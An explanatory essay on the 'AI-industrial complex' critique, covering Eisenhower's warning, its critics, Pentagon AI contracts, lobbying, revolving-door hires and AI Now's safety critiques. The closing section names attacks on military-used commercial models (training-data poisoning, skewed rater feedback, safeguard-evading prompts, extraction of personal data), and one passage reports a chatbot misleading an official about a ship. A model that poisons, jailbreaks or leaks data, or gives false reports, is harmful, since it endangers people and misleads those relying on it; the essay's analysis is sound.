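# The "AI-industrial complex" critique: who makes it and what it claims

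## Eisenhower's warning and the critics who apply it to AI

"AI-industrial complex" is a critical name for the combined influence of artificial intelligence companies and the parts of the US government that buy from them, above all the military. It adapts "military-industrial complex", President Dwight Eisenhower's 1961 name for the combined influence of a large permanent military and a large arms industry. Critics who take up the idea claim that AI firms capture public policy, that secrecy hides what the state buys and uses, that profit drives the push for military AI, and that the partnership crowds out democratic oversight.

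Critics have used several phrases in print, including "military-AI complex", "tech-industrial complex" and "techno-military-industrial-academic complex". Weinberger and Panter (2026) added another in November with *The Pentagon-Silicon Complex and the Rise of the Neo-Primes*, in which they ask what happens when the military depends on technologies it does not own.

### The 1961 address

Eisenhower gave his warning on television on January 17, 1961, three days before he left office. He was a five-star general and did not oppose military spending. *Beyond the Iron Triangle* (Salisbury, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the military-industrial complex, notes that Eisenhower's administration kept military budgets at $42 billion to $49 billion a year, three to four times the level during the short demobilization after the Second World War.

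Eisenhower's argument in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)* starts from a change in how America armed itself. He told viewers that the country had no arms industry until the Second World War, and that makers of plowshares made swords when a war required them. By 1961 it had a permanent arms industry, three and a half million people worked in the defense establishment, and annual military spending exceeded the net income of all American corporations. Eisenhower accepted "the imperative need for this development", but he feared "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought", in the councils of government. The danger he described could therefore arise without anyone plotting it.

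He then turned to research, which had grown so costly that Washington was paying for a rising share of it. He warned that federal jobs and project money might come to dominate the nation's scholars, until a government contract replaced curiosity as the reason for doing science. He also saw an "equal and opposite danger", that public policy might "become the captive of a scientific-technological elite". His safeguard against the arms complex was "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry", and he proposed no law or agency.

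### How the warnings reached AI

The ethicist Wendell Wallach applied Eisenhower's warning about scholars in *The techno-military-industrial-academic complex* (2022), a response to a $15.3 million gift to Yale from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chairman. Wallach had been an affiliated scholar at Yale since 2001. The gift set up a program on "Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technologies, and National Power". Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Wallach argued that its report, along with a book Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher, was stoking a new Cold War with China. Wallach wrote that Schmidt was meanwhile working to win defense contracts for firms in which he had a stake.

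A Yale director assured Wallach that the program needed critical perspectives. Wallach replied that institutions often co-opt their critics, and that the choice of "National Power" rather than "International Cooperation" for the title made the program's ideology plain. His evidence is weak, because he points to a donor with an interest and a program with a telling name but doesn't identify any research that the money changed. He also reverses Eisenhower's warning, which was about federal money in universities, whereas Schmidt's money is private.

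Kevin Frazier, a law scholar with ties to the libertarian Cato Institute, took up Eisenhower's warning about unwarranted influence. In *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex*, Frazier (2024) criticized the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum on AI, which directed federal agencies to help companies build frontier models and to use those models for national security. Google had spent upward of $100 million training Gemini, and the cost of training a leading model was growing by perhaps 2.4 times a year, so only a few companies could afford it. Frazier argued that if the government sped up its purchasing, those companies would win the contracts before others could catch up. The state would then depend on them as it depends on Boeing, whose troubles had led Congress to consider monitoring the company's finances. Frazier wanted more labs competing for contracts, de-escalation with China,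 and thoroughly vetted models even if they were slightly less advanced.

The US Department of Defense signed $200 million deals in 2025 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. Four companies is about the handful Frazier expected. But xAI was founded only in 2023, so a newcomer with enough capital could still win a contract.

Frazier also changes Eisenhower's warning slightly. He describes private industry capturing the military, while Eisenhower described the two together putting pressure on elected government.

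Two months after Frazier's article, Joe Biden applied Eisenhower's warning more loosely in his own farewell speech, *'I Want to Warn the Country'* (Biden, 2025). He quoted Eisenhower on the "disastrous rise of misplaced power" and warned of a "tech-industrial complex". He then discussed misinformation, failing newspapers and social media companies that had given up fact-checking, and said AI could threaten rights, privacy and work without safeguards. He did not mention military contracts. The passage follows a longer one about an oligarchy of the very rich, so it is closest to Eisenhower's warning about a "scientific-technological elite", although the words Biden quoted come from the part about arms. Biden also insisted that America, not China, must lead in AI. The memorandum Frazier criticised, which Biden's own administration had issued, rests on the same premise.

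### The critics and their politics

William Hartung campaigned against the arms trade before he turned to AI. His essay for the progressive site Common Dreams cites Eisenhower at the beginning and end and describes two camps competing for Pentagon money. One is the five big prime contractors, companies such as Lockheed Martin that contract directly with the Pentagon for major weapons. The other is the military-tech sector, made up of Palantir, SpaceX and the drone maker Anduril. Hartung concedes that Anduril's manifesto is a "remarkably apt critique" of the old firms' overruns and delays. But he doubts the promise of cheap, war-winning technology, because such technology has disappointed before, from the "electronic battlefield" of Vietnam to Ronald Reagan's missile shield. He fears a "techno-autocracy" in which technologists get elected government out of their way. Yet he reports that the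 old contractors still receive the vast bulk of weapons spending and have far stronger ties to Congress, which limits how much the newcomers can have captured so far.

Much of the detailed evidence comes from two research organizations in New York. AI Now, which studies the power of technology companies, focuses largely on whether military AI systems are safe. The Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, draws its evidence from contracts, lobbying and careers. Neither argument depends on Eisenhower's authority. For example, a targeting system can be unsafe even if its maker has no influence in Washington.

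Wallach, Frazier, Biden and Hartung all invoke Eisenhower by name. Matthew Petti and Spencer Ackerman express similar alarm but argue from different starting points, Petti from the libertarian right and Ackerman from the left.

Petti's October 2026 article in Reason, "The Pentagon Is Eating Silicon Valley", reviews Sharon Weinberger's book *Valley of Death*. He argues that military money leads entrepreneurs to plan around taxpayer-funded contracts and state-enforced monopolies, at consumers' expense. The venture capitalist Clayton Williams told Weinberger that every drone company he had five years earlier was trying to sell delivery drones to Walmart, and that they are now "military-first", with 90 percent of their revenue from the military. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, expects every soldier to wear augmented-reality devices before every consumer does.

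One investor's portfolio cannot establish a trend across an industry, and Petti himself recalls that the early semiconductor makers mostly supplied the military, so Silicon Valley was never purely civilian to begin with. Still, Petti sees the state, as a rich customer, shaping the companies, whereas most critics look for the companies' influence over the state.

Ackerman, a journalist who covers the security state, wants the government to take over the AI companies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left in the hands of oligarchs. After readers took this for a bailout, he wrote *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), which argues that the owners should get nothing. It suggests that the government could take the companies using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry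 for national defense.

Ackerman's case is about sovereignty. He argues that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state while their own researchers predict mass death, and that people outside the labs cannot tell whether those predictions are sincere or a way to inflate share prices. He opens with a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress, which would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill up to 50. That is unfair, since a threshold for blocking a product does not permit every harm below it. His better point, that a company was writing the rule that would bind it, still holds.

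Confiscation would conflict with the US Constitution, which requires just compensation when the state takes private property. Adam Thierer had already made a broader objection in June, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing that every technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. Nationalization also raises a problem for Ackerman, because Eisenhower's complex included the military as well as industry, and nationalization would give AI to the same state whose security agencies Ackerman distrusts. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how far voters can control those agencies, and he and Petti would be unlikely to agree about that.

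### Four claims and what would test them

The central charge is capture, meaning that public decisions come to serve the industry they should direct or regulate. High spending alone does not show capture, because a government facing a real threat would also spend heavily. Eisenhower himself thought the huge spending of his day was necessary. Better evidence is a decision that benefits the seller but departs from what the buyer wanted, as when Congress funds weapons the Pentagon did not request, or a rule that is weakened after the companies it binds lobby against it. Evidence against capture includes officials canceling a program, blocking a merger or passing a regulation over the industry's objections.

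The existence of classified programs isn't enough to support the secrecy claim, because armies keep secrets for reasons unrelated to contractors. The critics have to find cases where secrecy shields a company or an official from scrutiny, such as when legislators ask for prices, test failures or error rates and don't get them. Reason, citing CNN, describes a possible example. Someone at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to write a report that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran, and US forces nearly attacked the ship before they realized that the chatbot had misled the official. The incident would support the claim if Congress learned of the error from the press rather than through official channels. The claim is weaker if overseers with clearance routinely see what they ask for and contract records are open enough for outsiders to trace the spending.

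The claim about profit can be tested by asking whether financial interest explains the push for military AI better than other motives do, such as fear of China or the demands of commanders. An older version of the theory had a crude measure in the stock market. *Testing the Theory of the Military-Industrial Complex* (1973) reports that some analysts believed war scares drive the Dow Jones up and peace scares drive it down. Even if they do, that shows only who gains from war, not who decides to wage it. Stronger evidence would be companies dropping their limits on military work just as large contracts came within reach, or people who publicly warned of a threat holding shares in the firms that sell the remedy, as Wallach says of Schmidt. Evidence against the claim would be companies turning down lucrative military work, or earning very little from it compared with their commercial business.

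Loss of democratic oversight is the hardest of the four to attribute to industry. *The Military-Industrial Complex*, a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, traces weak oversight to gaps in information and to agents who do not share the aims of the people they act for. The benefits go to a few contractors, while the cost is spread so widely across the public that few people bother to fight it. Signs of this would include private contract terms that settle questions a legislature would normally settle, or inspectors losing staff and access as purchases grow. Binding limits from Congress, or a court ruling that changes how the military uses a system, would count against the claim. But oversight can also weaken because a president wants fewer constraints or because Congress is not paying attention, in which case the companies benefit from the decline without causing it.

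### Is the concept any good?

In *Time to retire the phrase 'Military Industrial Complex'* (Responsible Statecraft, 2024), Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, objects that Eisenhower left out Congress and that the phrase now also omits the think tanks, lobbyists and industry-sponsored media that sustain the spending. He adds that it sounds conspiratorial, when everything he describes happens in the open. One of his examples is a general who announced a $21.4 billion bomber contract and was on the winning company's board six months after retiring. Grazier prefers "National Security Establishment". He accepts the warning itself, calling it "more real than ever", and his objection extends it to more institutions. He does not discuss the drawback that the more institutions the term covers, the harder it becomes to say what would refute the charge.

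Salisbury agrees that the phrase is vague and adds that writers almost always use it as an insult, but she keeps it. In her account, the complex's effects emerge without a plan, as soldiers, officials, companies and academics each follow their own incentives. She takes the waste and the gaps in capability as signs that nobody is in charge. This account fits Eisenhower's "unsought" influence well, and critics who adopt it don't have to prove a plot. She also finds that during the 2010s the balance within the complex shifted from the prime contractors toward smaller defense firms and large civilian technology companies.

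The economist Paul Krugman has called the term outmoded, partly because military spending takes a smaller share of the economy than it did in 1961. *What Paul Krugman gets wrong about the military industrial complex*, a defense of the term in Responsible Statecraft, replies that the budget has more than doubled since then after inflation and need not grow with the economy. By the test above, neither figure bears on capture. The article's stronger evidence is that Lockheed Martin and its peers routinely work with members of Congress to add money beyond the Pentagon's request, mostly for weapons built in those members' states. The article concedes that the arms makers did not bring about US involvement in Ukraine or Gaza, but accuses them of exploiting the war in Ukraine to win multi-year contracts and lighter scrutiny.

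The Curtiss-Wright Corporation is a harder case for those who believe that a contractor's size gives it influence. It was the second-largest manufacturer in America in 1945 and a leading maker of fighter aircraft and engines, yet it nearly disappeared even as the Korean War greatly increased military spending. *The Defense Monopoly* (1999), by Sapolsky and Gholz, says that the air force and navy tired of the company's constant demands for larger subsidies and decided that it did not deserve new prime contracts. From then on it placed third or fourth in every design competition it entered. Pratt & Whitney, which had often beaten it, also suffered in the early 1980s after refusing an air force request to make the F-16's engines more reliable. Sapolsky and Gholz attribute this to the state being the only buyer, which leaves a seller who antagonizes it with nowhere else to go.

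The same article offers defenders of the concept a reply. Sapolsky and Gholz argue that the armed services had that power while the Soviet threat was clear. Once it faded, Congress, whose members cared most about jobs in their districts, gained influence over procurement. Every military aircraft line, major private warship yard and military helicopter line that was open when the Cold War ended was still producing in 1999, with the help of some lobbying. When the navy tried to save money by concentrating submarine work in Connecticut, Congress made it share the work with a yard in Virginia. So whether the buyer or the industry gets its way can change from one decade to the next, depending on the threat and on who controls purchasing.

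AI companies resemble Curtiss-Wright only in part. Curtiss-Wright depended on military orders, whereas the makers of commercial AI models can sell to consumers and businesses. Losing the Pentagon as a customer would hurt such a company but not necessarily put it out of business, so the military has less power over it. The company also has less reason to lobby for military money, unless it has already given up its civilian business, as the drone makers in Williams's portfolio have.

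## Evidence from contracts, lobbying and careers

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, a pilot in which Google, Palantir and other companies built software to pick out people and objects in drone footage and satellite images. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, calls it arguably the US military's most significant AI project. After thousands of Google employees protested in 2018, Google let its contract lapse, which barely affected the company. Palantir, a data company that Peter Thiel and Alex Karp helped start after the September 11 attacks, continued the work, and its targeting and command software, Maven Smart System, grew out of the project. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the system through 2029, almost three times what it budgeted in 2024, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), the Brennan Center's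 main study of the subject.

Google later returned to military work. In 2025 it dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons and won one of the Pentagon's four awards for foundation models, which are large AI models that can do many tasks. *The Militarization of Silicon Valley* (2025), by Sheera Frenkel in The New York Times, reported that Meta and OpenAI had removed similar bans. The timing fits the claim that profit drives the push for military AI. But the companies could also have changed their views because of China or the war in Ukraine, and the awards were small for companies of this size.

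In June 2025 the army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew of Thinking Machines Lab, formerly of OpenAI. The army says they advise on AI and have no part in its contracts. But an adviser can help his employer without working on contracts. Tech Policy Press reports in *Booming Military Spending on AI is a Windfall for Tech* that Meta had just agreed to build an augmented-reality headset for soldiers with Anduril. Bosworth had also told a conference that the "tides have turned" toward defense work and that the industry hoped to return to its Cold War history.

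That history is the starting point of Weinberger's *Valley of Death* (2026), the book that Petti reviewed. According to the publisher, Weinberger argues that the military and the spy agencies helped to create Silicon Valley, and that some of the Valley's biggest companies owe much of their success to the Pentagon and the CIA. In her account, the old alliance between elected leaders and unelected chief executives began to change with the War on Terror and has changed faster under Donald Trump. According to an endorsement of the book, private individuals and start-ups, not government scientists, are developing the most advanced weapons for the first time in US history. That exaggerates the novelty, since companies such as Curtiss-Wright were designing fighter aircraft in the 1940s.

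### How much the Pentagon buys

Toh and Ayoub based their study on federal procurement data, other public records and interviews. They compared how fast the 100 contractors with the highest defense revenue in fiscal 2025 had grown since 2016. They then compared Palantir and Anduril each with the 20 contractors closest to it in the year it first earned more than $10 million from defense (2011 for Palantir and 2019 for Anduril). William Hartung and two AI Now researchers, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, commented on drafts, so the critics' studies are not entirely independent of one another.

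Anduril had the fastest median annual growth in defense revenue of the 100 companies, at 143 percent, and Palantir came fifth, at 54 percent. Their compound growth rates were lower. Anduril's defense revenue rose from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in 2025, or about 80 percent a year, and Palantir's rose from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025, or about 34 percent a year. Fast growth is poor evidence of political influence, since the German missile maker Diehl Defence came second and the construction companies Tutor Perini, Nan and Kiewit grew about as fast as Palantir.

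Palantir and Anduril are still small beside the prime contractors. Lockheed Martin had $76 billion in defense revenue in fiscal 2025, and the two companies together had about 2.4 percent as much.

Much larger numbers circulate because writers often quote contract ceilings, the most that the government may spend. *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley Are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (2024), by the anthropologist Roberto González, found that the five largest military contracts with major technology firms between 2018 and 2022 had combined ceilings of at least $53 billion. Actual spending can be far lower. In 2022 the Pentagon signed a cloud computing contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle that had a $9 billion ceiling, and by March 2026 the Pentagon had ordered $1 billion of work. Palantir's 2025 agreement with the army has a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years. The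 Brennan Center's appendix lists less than 1 percent of that, $71 million, as committed so far.

Even the maximum values of military contracts are small for companies with a large commercial business. Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon award was worth up to $200 million. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2026, reports that the company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, more than seven times as much, to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors. A company that can afford that settlement probably doesn't shape its whole strategy around the award, and Anthropic has risked its Pentagon business in a dispute over how the military may use its models.

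A company's owners can also gain from a rise in expected military demand long before the Pentagon pays for anything, because the company's valuation depends on what investors expect it to earn later. Investors valued Anduril at $60 billion in 2026, about 66 times its defense revenue for fiscal 2025. If that ratio held, an extra $100 million a year in military sales would add $6.6 billion to the company's value. Even if it didn't, executives and early investors who own shares have a reason to persuade people that the military needs more AI. They also have a reason to fear cuts to the Pentagon's plans, because the share price already reflects years of expected growth. The motive is weaker at a company like Anthropic, which can promise investors growth in much bigger markets.

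Outsiders cannot establish how much the Pentagon pays these companies, because public databases leave out classified contracts and don't always name the company that made a product bought through a reseller. Palantir reported about $4.5 billion in revenue for 2025, more than half of it from governments, while Toh and Ayoub could trace $903 million to US defense contracts. Other agencies and foreign governments must account for much of the remaining government revenue, but outsiders can't tell how much.

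According to the Bulletin, Palantir's total from the Defense Department since 2008 was "at least $1.4 billion". That is probably much too low, because just nine of the military contracts in the Brennan Center's appendix add up to about $1.5 billion in commitments.

### Lobbying and campaign money

The prime contractors spend more on lobbying than the newcomers, but the gap is much narrower than the gap in sales. The table uses Toh and Ayoub's figures, and the last column shows each company's lobbying spending divided by its defense revenue.

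| Company | Defense revenue, fiscal 2025 | Lobbying, 2025 | Lobbying per $1,000 of defense revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $76 billion | $11.7 million | $0.15 |
| RTX | $35 billion | $10.6 million | $0.30 |
| Palantir | $903 million | $4.4 million | $4.87 |
| Anduril | $912 million | $1.7 million | $1.86 |

Palantir's lobbying has about doubled since 2020 and Anduril's has tripled, while Lockheed's and RTX's fell slightly. The comparison is rough, because Palantir also sells to immigration authorities and private companies and may lobby on that business too. A company trying to break into a market may also need to lobby more per dollar of sales than one that already dominates it. The newcomers are also copying the primes' practice of spreading jobs across many congressional districts. California-based Anduril has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and plans more in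 Ohio and Rhode Island. Sapolsky and Gholz argue that such widely spread jobs gave Congress a reason to protect production lines after the Cold War.

In the Bulletin's July article, the journalist Bernice Yeung examined nine AI companies. Their spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, the companies and their employees also increased their campaign contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60 percent.

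Yeung chose companies that had recently won awards from the Pentagon's AI office, or that owned a large stake in a winner. A group chosen this way will almost always show growth, and two companies with such awards, Anthropic and xAI, did not exist ten years ago. Political giving also usually rises in presidential election years, and 2024 was one. Yeung calls the sums modest compared with what the five big prime defense contractors spend.

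The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, gave the Bulletin $315,975 for articles on how AI developers gain power in politics, information and military systems, according to its grant notice, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025). With this support, the Bulletin launched a year-long series, *The AI Power Trip* (2025), whose subjects include the military-industrial complex. The funding gives readers a reason to check the counts, and they can check those for lobbying and campaign money against public records.

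AI companies and investors are also spending on elections. In August 2025 a group that included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale and OpenAI's cofounder Greg Brockman set up Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes candidates who want to slow AI down. Toh and Ayoub compare it to a cryptocurrency committee that spent heavily to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. Leading the Future focuses on AI regulation, though, and a candidate who favors light regulation can still vote against a weapons program.

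### Careers

Toh and Ayoub list eight people whom the second Trump administration recruited from defense technology companies and investment firms. Three had worked for the technology companies. Michael Obadal, now undersecretary of the army, was at Anduril, and has promised to give up his remaining stock in the company and stay out of most matters that affect its finances. Jacob Helberg of the State Department advised Palantir, and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios was at Scale AI, which labels and tests data for the military. The other five came from investment firms. They include Stephen Feinberg, now deputy secretary of defense, who ran Cerberus Capital Management, and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

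The Pentagon's outside advisers have similar ties. *Half the Members of Trump's New Pentagon Policy Board Work in Military Industry* (Cleveland-Stout, 2026) covers the Defense Policy Board members whom the administration appointed in the summer. They include Andreessen, whose firm has a defense technology fund, and Theo Wold of Palantir.

People also move from government to the companies. *The defense revolving-door, Silicon Valley edition* (Mecklin, 2026) traced links between the two armed services committees in Congress and more than 100 contractors, consultants and lobbyists. It counted 21 former members of Congress and 10 former senior staff, according to a summary in Responsible Statecraft, *31 ex-lawmakers, staffers joined military firms in past 10 years*. Mike Gallagher, a former member of the House committee, is now an executive at Palantir. Christian Brose, a former staff director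 of the Senate committee, is Anduril's chief strategy officer.

Mecklin's evidence is too weak to support his claim that his report is the "most direct explanation" yet of why the defense budget keeps rising. Thirty-one hires in ten years is about three a year, from two committees with many members and staff, and the total combines AI companies with traditional contractors. Mecklin also gives an innocent reason for hiring these people, that they understand how Congress pays for defense.

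Some individual cases are more troubling. Chris Vieson, a former staff director of the House committee, sits on a national commission that advises Congress on the future of the navy. He is also a registered lobbyist for Saronic, which makes unmanned vessels, and the commission is considering wider use of them. In December 2025, five months after xAI won its Pentagon award, Lisa McClain, a member of the committee, disclosed that her husband had bought between $100,000 and $250,000 of the company's stock.

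Eric Schmidt is the clearest example of someone with a financial interest helping to write policy. In 2018 Congress set up the AI commission that he chaired, and in 2021 Congress wrote more than 100 of its recommendations into law with support from both parties. Other critics shared Wallach's objection, because Schmidt was investing in AI start-ups while the commission urged the military to spend more on AI and adopt it faster. Schmidt had real influence, but to show capture, a critic would have to find a recommendation that helped his investments and that a disinterested commission would not have made.

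The Bulletin reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and at the time a former White House adviser on AI, adjusted a draft order on reviewing new AI models and then endorsed it. The order Trump signed was softer than the earlier version and asks companies to submit models voluntarily, 30 days before release. An investor in the industry therefore helped shape the text of a rule that affects it. However, the order covers public releases, not military purchases.

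The Pentagon wants to make such moves easier. Since 2017, a law that Senator John McCain introduced has barred senior officials from lobbying the department for up to two years after they leave. Responsible Statecraft reports that in 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to drop key parts of the law.

### Weaker rules on prices

If a company has no competitors, the Pentagon has little way of knowing whether its price is fair. A 1962 law, the Truth in Negotiations Act, therefore requires contractors to disclose their costs and certify that the figures are accurate. If the figures are wrong, the government can claim money back.

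Congress has gradually exempted most contracts from the law. It originally applied to contracts above $100,000, and in 2025 Congress raised the threshold to $10 million. Inflation alone would have raised it to about $1.1 million. Companies that don't usually sell to the military are exempt, and so are "commercial" products, which since the 1990s have included military equipment that resembles civilian products. The Pentagon used this exemption to buy Maven Smart System licenses and Anduril drone vessels. Toh and Ayoub object that the civilian versions do not handle classified data or carry weapons, so a buyer can learn little from their prices. Honeywell, an older contractor, doubled the price of the Chinook helicopter's engine after the government classed it as commercial.

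The Pentagon can also bypass its normal purchasing rules by using agreements called "other transactions". Spending on them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them one of two default ways to buy software. Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon purchasing who encouraged their use in some cases, told the Bulletin that they carry a risk of corruption and sweetheart deals. The department's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the Pentagon did not know how many it had or what they were worth. This gap in the Pentagon's own records supports the secrecy claim better than any classified program does.

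The companies had asked for these agreements. Schmidt praised them to Congress in 2018, Sankar told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the Pentagon should be more comfortable with them, and Andreessen's firm promoted them in 2025. This looks like one of the signs of capture, in which a rule weakens after the companies it binds lobby against it.

A good reply is that officials also wanted the change, and wanted it first. Donald Rumsfeld complained in 2001, before Palantir existed, that the Pentagon's regulations were driving businesses away. In 2016 Lauren Dailey, a purchasing specialist at the Pentagon's new Silicon Valley office, noticed that Congress had just allowed other transactions to lead straight to production contracts. She wanted to use them because technology companies had so many other customers that the Pentagon was "not even an important minority buyer". Most of the money has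 also gone to the traditional primes rather than the newcomers.

This reply assumes that what the Pentagon wants is separate from what its suppliers want. The appointments make that harder to assume, since the deputy secretary used to run a firm that invests heavily in defense contractors. Contracts and lobbying disclosures show who was paid and who had access, but not whether an official would have decided differently without the industry's advice. Finding that out would require internal memos and meeting records.

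### The companies' case for disruption

The new companies say they are the remedy for a captured Pentagon. Sankar's *The Defense Reformation* (2024) begins with a 1993 dinner at which William Perry, then deputy defense secretary, told contractors to expect deep cuts. Dozens of companies merged into five over the next two decades, and Sankar argues that defense lost touch with commercial innovation. In a passage quoted in Glickman's *The War Over Defense Tech*, Sankar writes that the result has neither the supposed benefits of central planning nor the "far superior" benefits of a free market. He calls for speed, deregulation and more competition. Anduril likewise argues in its manifesto, *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, that the Pentagon should buy technology the way private industry does.

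Much of this is right. Toh and Ayoub agree that the mergers slowed innovation and left the military short of suppliers. The five primes still receive about a third of what the Pentagon commits to contracts each year. They were also hard to challenge, and in 2016 Palantir had to sue the army on the way to winning a contract. The lawsuit shows that Palantir had not captured the army, at least by then.

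Smaller companies do sometimes win contracts. In 2025 the start-up Enabled Intelligence beat its larger rival Scale AI to one for data labeling, worth up to $708 million.

Toh and Ayoub worry that a few technology companies will replace the prime contractors. The army has combined all 75 of its Palantir contracts into one agreement. Palantir also benefits when some of its apparent competitors win contracts. The drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI rely on it for key components, and Anthropic has supplied its model to the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI and hired its chief executive. Toh and Ayoub say it is too early to know whether the new contracts will bring real competition. Measured by sales, Palantir and Anduril are still too small to form an oligopoly, but a company whose software others depend on can be hard to replace well before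 its revenue approaches Lockheed's.

The army's headset program supports both sides. The army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion and had spent about $1.5 billion by 2023, when a congressman revealed that most of the soldiers who tried the headset reported at least one physical impairment. In 2025 the army moved the work from Microsoft to Anduril, an eight-year-old challenger, as Sankar would want. But Anduril was already a partner on the project, and the army transferred the existing contract to it with the $22 billion ceiling unchanged.

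## AI Now's studies of military AI and the dispute over who sets its limits

The AI Now Institute has published three studies on whether military AI systems are safe enough to use and who should decide that. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was a safety engineer for nuclear, defense and aviation systems before she worked on OpenAI's first safety frameworks. She believes AI companies have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering but dropped its standards.

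### Starr's rule

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, build their case on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr held that experts should estimate how much harm a technology might do and what would reduce it, while society, through its elected representatives and regulators, should decide how much of that harm to accept. He thought it was a sign of autocracy when experts made that decision. Starr did not oppose the arms race. He had helped develop the Hiroshima bomb and thought Truman was right to use atomic weapons.

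Starr himself recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He kept to his rule, because he only recommended the limit and left the decision to others. But his recommendation shows how much an expert can influence the decision by proposing the number that everyone else debates.

Khlaaf and West say that AI companies now set the risk thresholds their own systems must meet, because governments have not agreed on any. They say the companies defend quick military adoption by pointing to China and to speculative catastrophes. Their main example is the changed meaning of "safety case". In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets an existing threshold for acceptable safety in a particular use and setting. Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety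 case to set the threshold. Other proposals would use one to show that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define a catastrophe or say how small the chance must be.

The meaning of "red-teaming" has also changed. In computer security, it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organization detects it and responds. AI companies use the term for prompting a model to give harmful answers and then adjusting its safeguards. Khlaaf and West object that this reveals little about how the model would perform in a specific use, such as a targeting system. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than testing vehicles in general.

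Words often change meaning between fields, which does harm only if it misleads someone. Khlaaf and West warn that officers who know the older meanings could approve an unsafe system, but they don't claim that this has happened.

They also argue that two kinds of secrecy compound each other, because companies hide how they build their models and the military classifies how it uses them. However, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes how cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before the military uses it. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. So Anthropic is not the only judge of its product, although the public still can't tell how demanding the tests are.

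### What a failure rate means in targeting

Khlaaf and West show what a proper threshold looks like by reproducing a scale of "safety integrity levels" that engineers use. The last column below converts the percentages into failures per 1,000 uses.

| Level | Chance of failure at each use | Failures in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (strictest) | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.1 to 1 |
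| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 to 10 |
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |

A system that fails in 5 percent of uses would fail 50 times in 1,000 and meet only the lowest level. The strictest level allows at most one failure in 10,000 uses. Some military software may not meet even the lowest level. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, reports that Project Maven's image recognition can drop below 30 percent accuracy in desert terrain, which would mean more than 700 errors in 1,000 uses.

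The scale doesn't fit target identification very well, though. Engineers use it for safety functions, such as a valve that must close when pressure gets too high. If the valve fails, the protection is gone. Targeting software can fail by missing a rocket launcher or by mistaking a farm truck for one, and the second error is usually worse for civilians. Analysts may also discard a false match before anyone fires, so a 5 percent error rate in the software doesn't mean that 5 percent of strikes hit the wrong target. To apply the scale sensibly, the military would have to rate the whole process, including human review, and count wrongful strikes as failures.

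Khlaaf and West reject human performance as the standard for judging military AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. This is hard to accept in full, because a commander who turns the software off has to rely on analysts, who also make mistakes. If software and analysts together killed fewer civilians than analysts alone, rejecting the software would mean more civilian deaths. But the average error rate isn't all that matters, since a flawed model can repeat the same mistake everywhere the military uses it, while analysts tend to make different mistakes from one another.

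### Commercial models in the kill chain

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had already argued that commercial foundation models might be unfit for military use. They thought policymakers worried too much about whether AI could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and too little about armies already using AI for surveillance and targeting.

One of AI Now's concerns is the personal data used to train commercial models. Companies scrape information about ordinary people from the web or buy it from brokers. Attackers can recover some of it just by querying a model, so an adversary might use a commercial product to find people it wants to watch or kill.

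Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that commercial models give attackers new ways into military systems. Someone could plant poisoned examples on websites that a company will later use for training. The workers who rate a model's answers could deliberately skew their ratings, and attackers can get around a model's safeguards with carefully worded prompts. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore suggest that militaries may need separate models, built without commercial sources. They concede that these models would still make errors and that attackers could still extract data from them.

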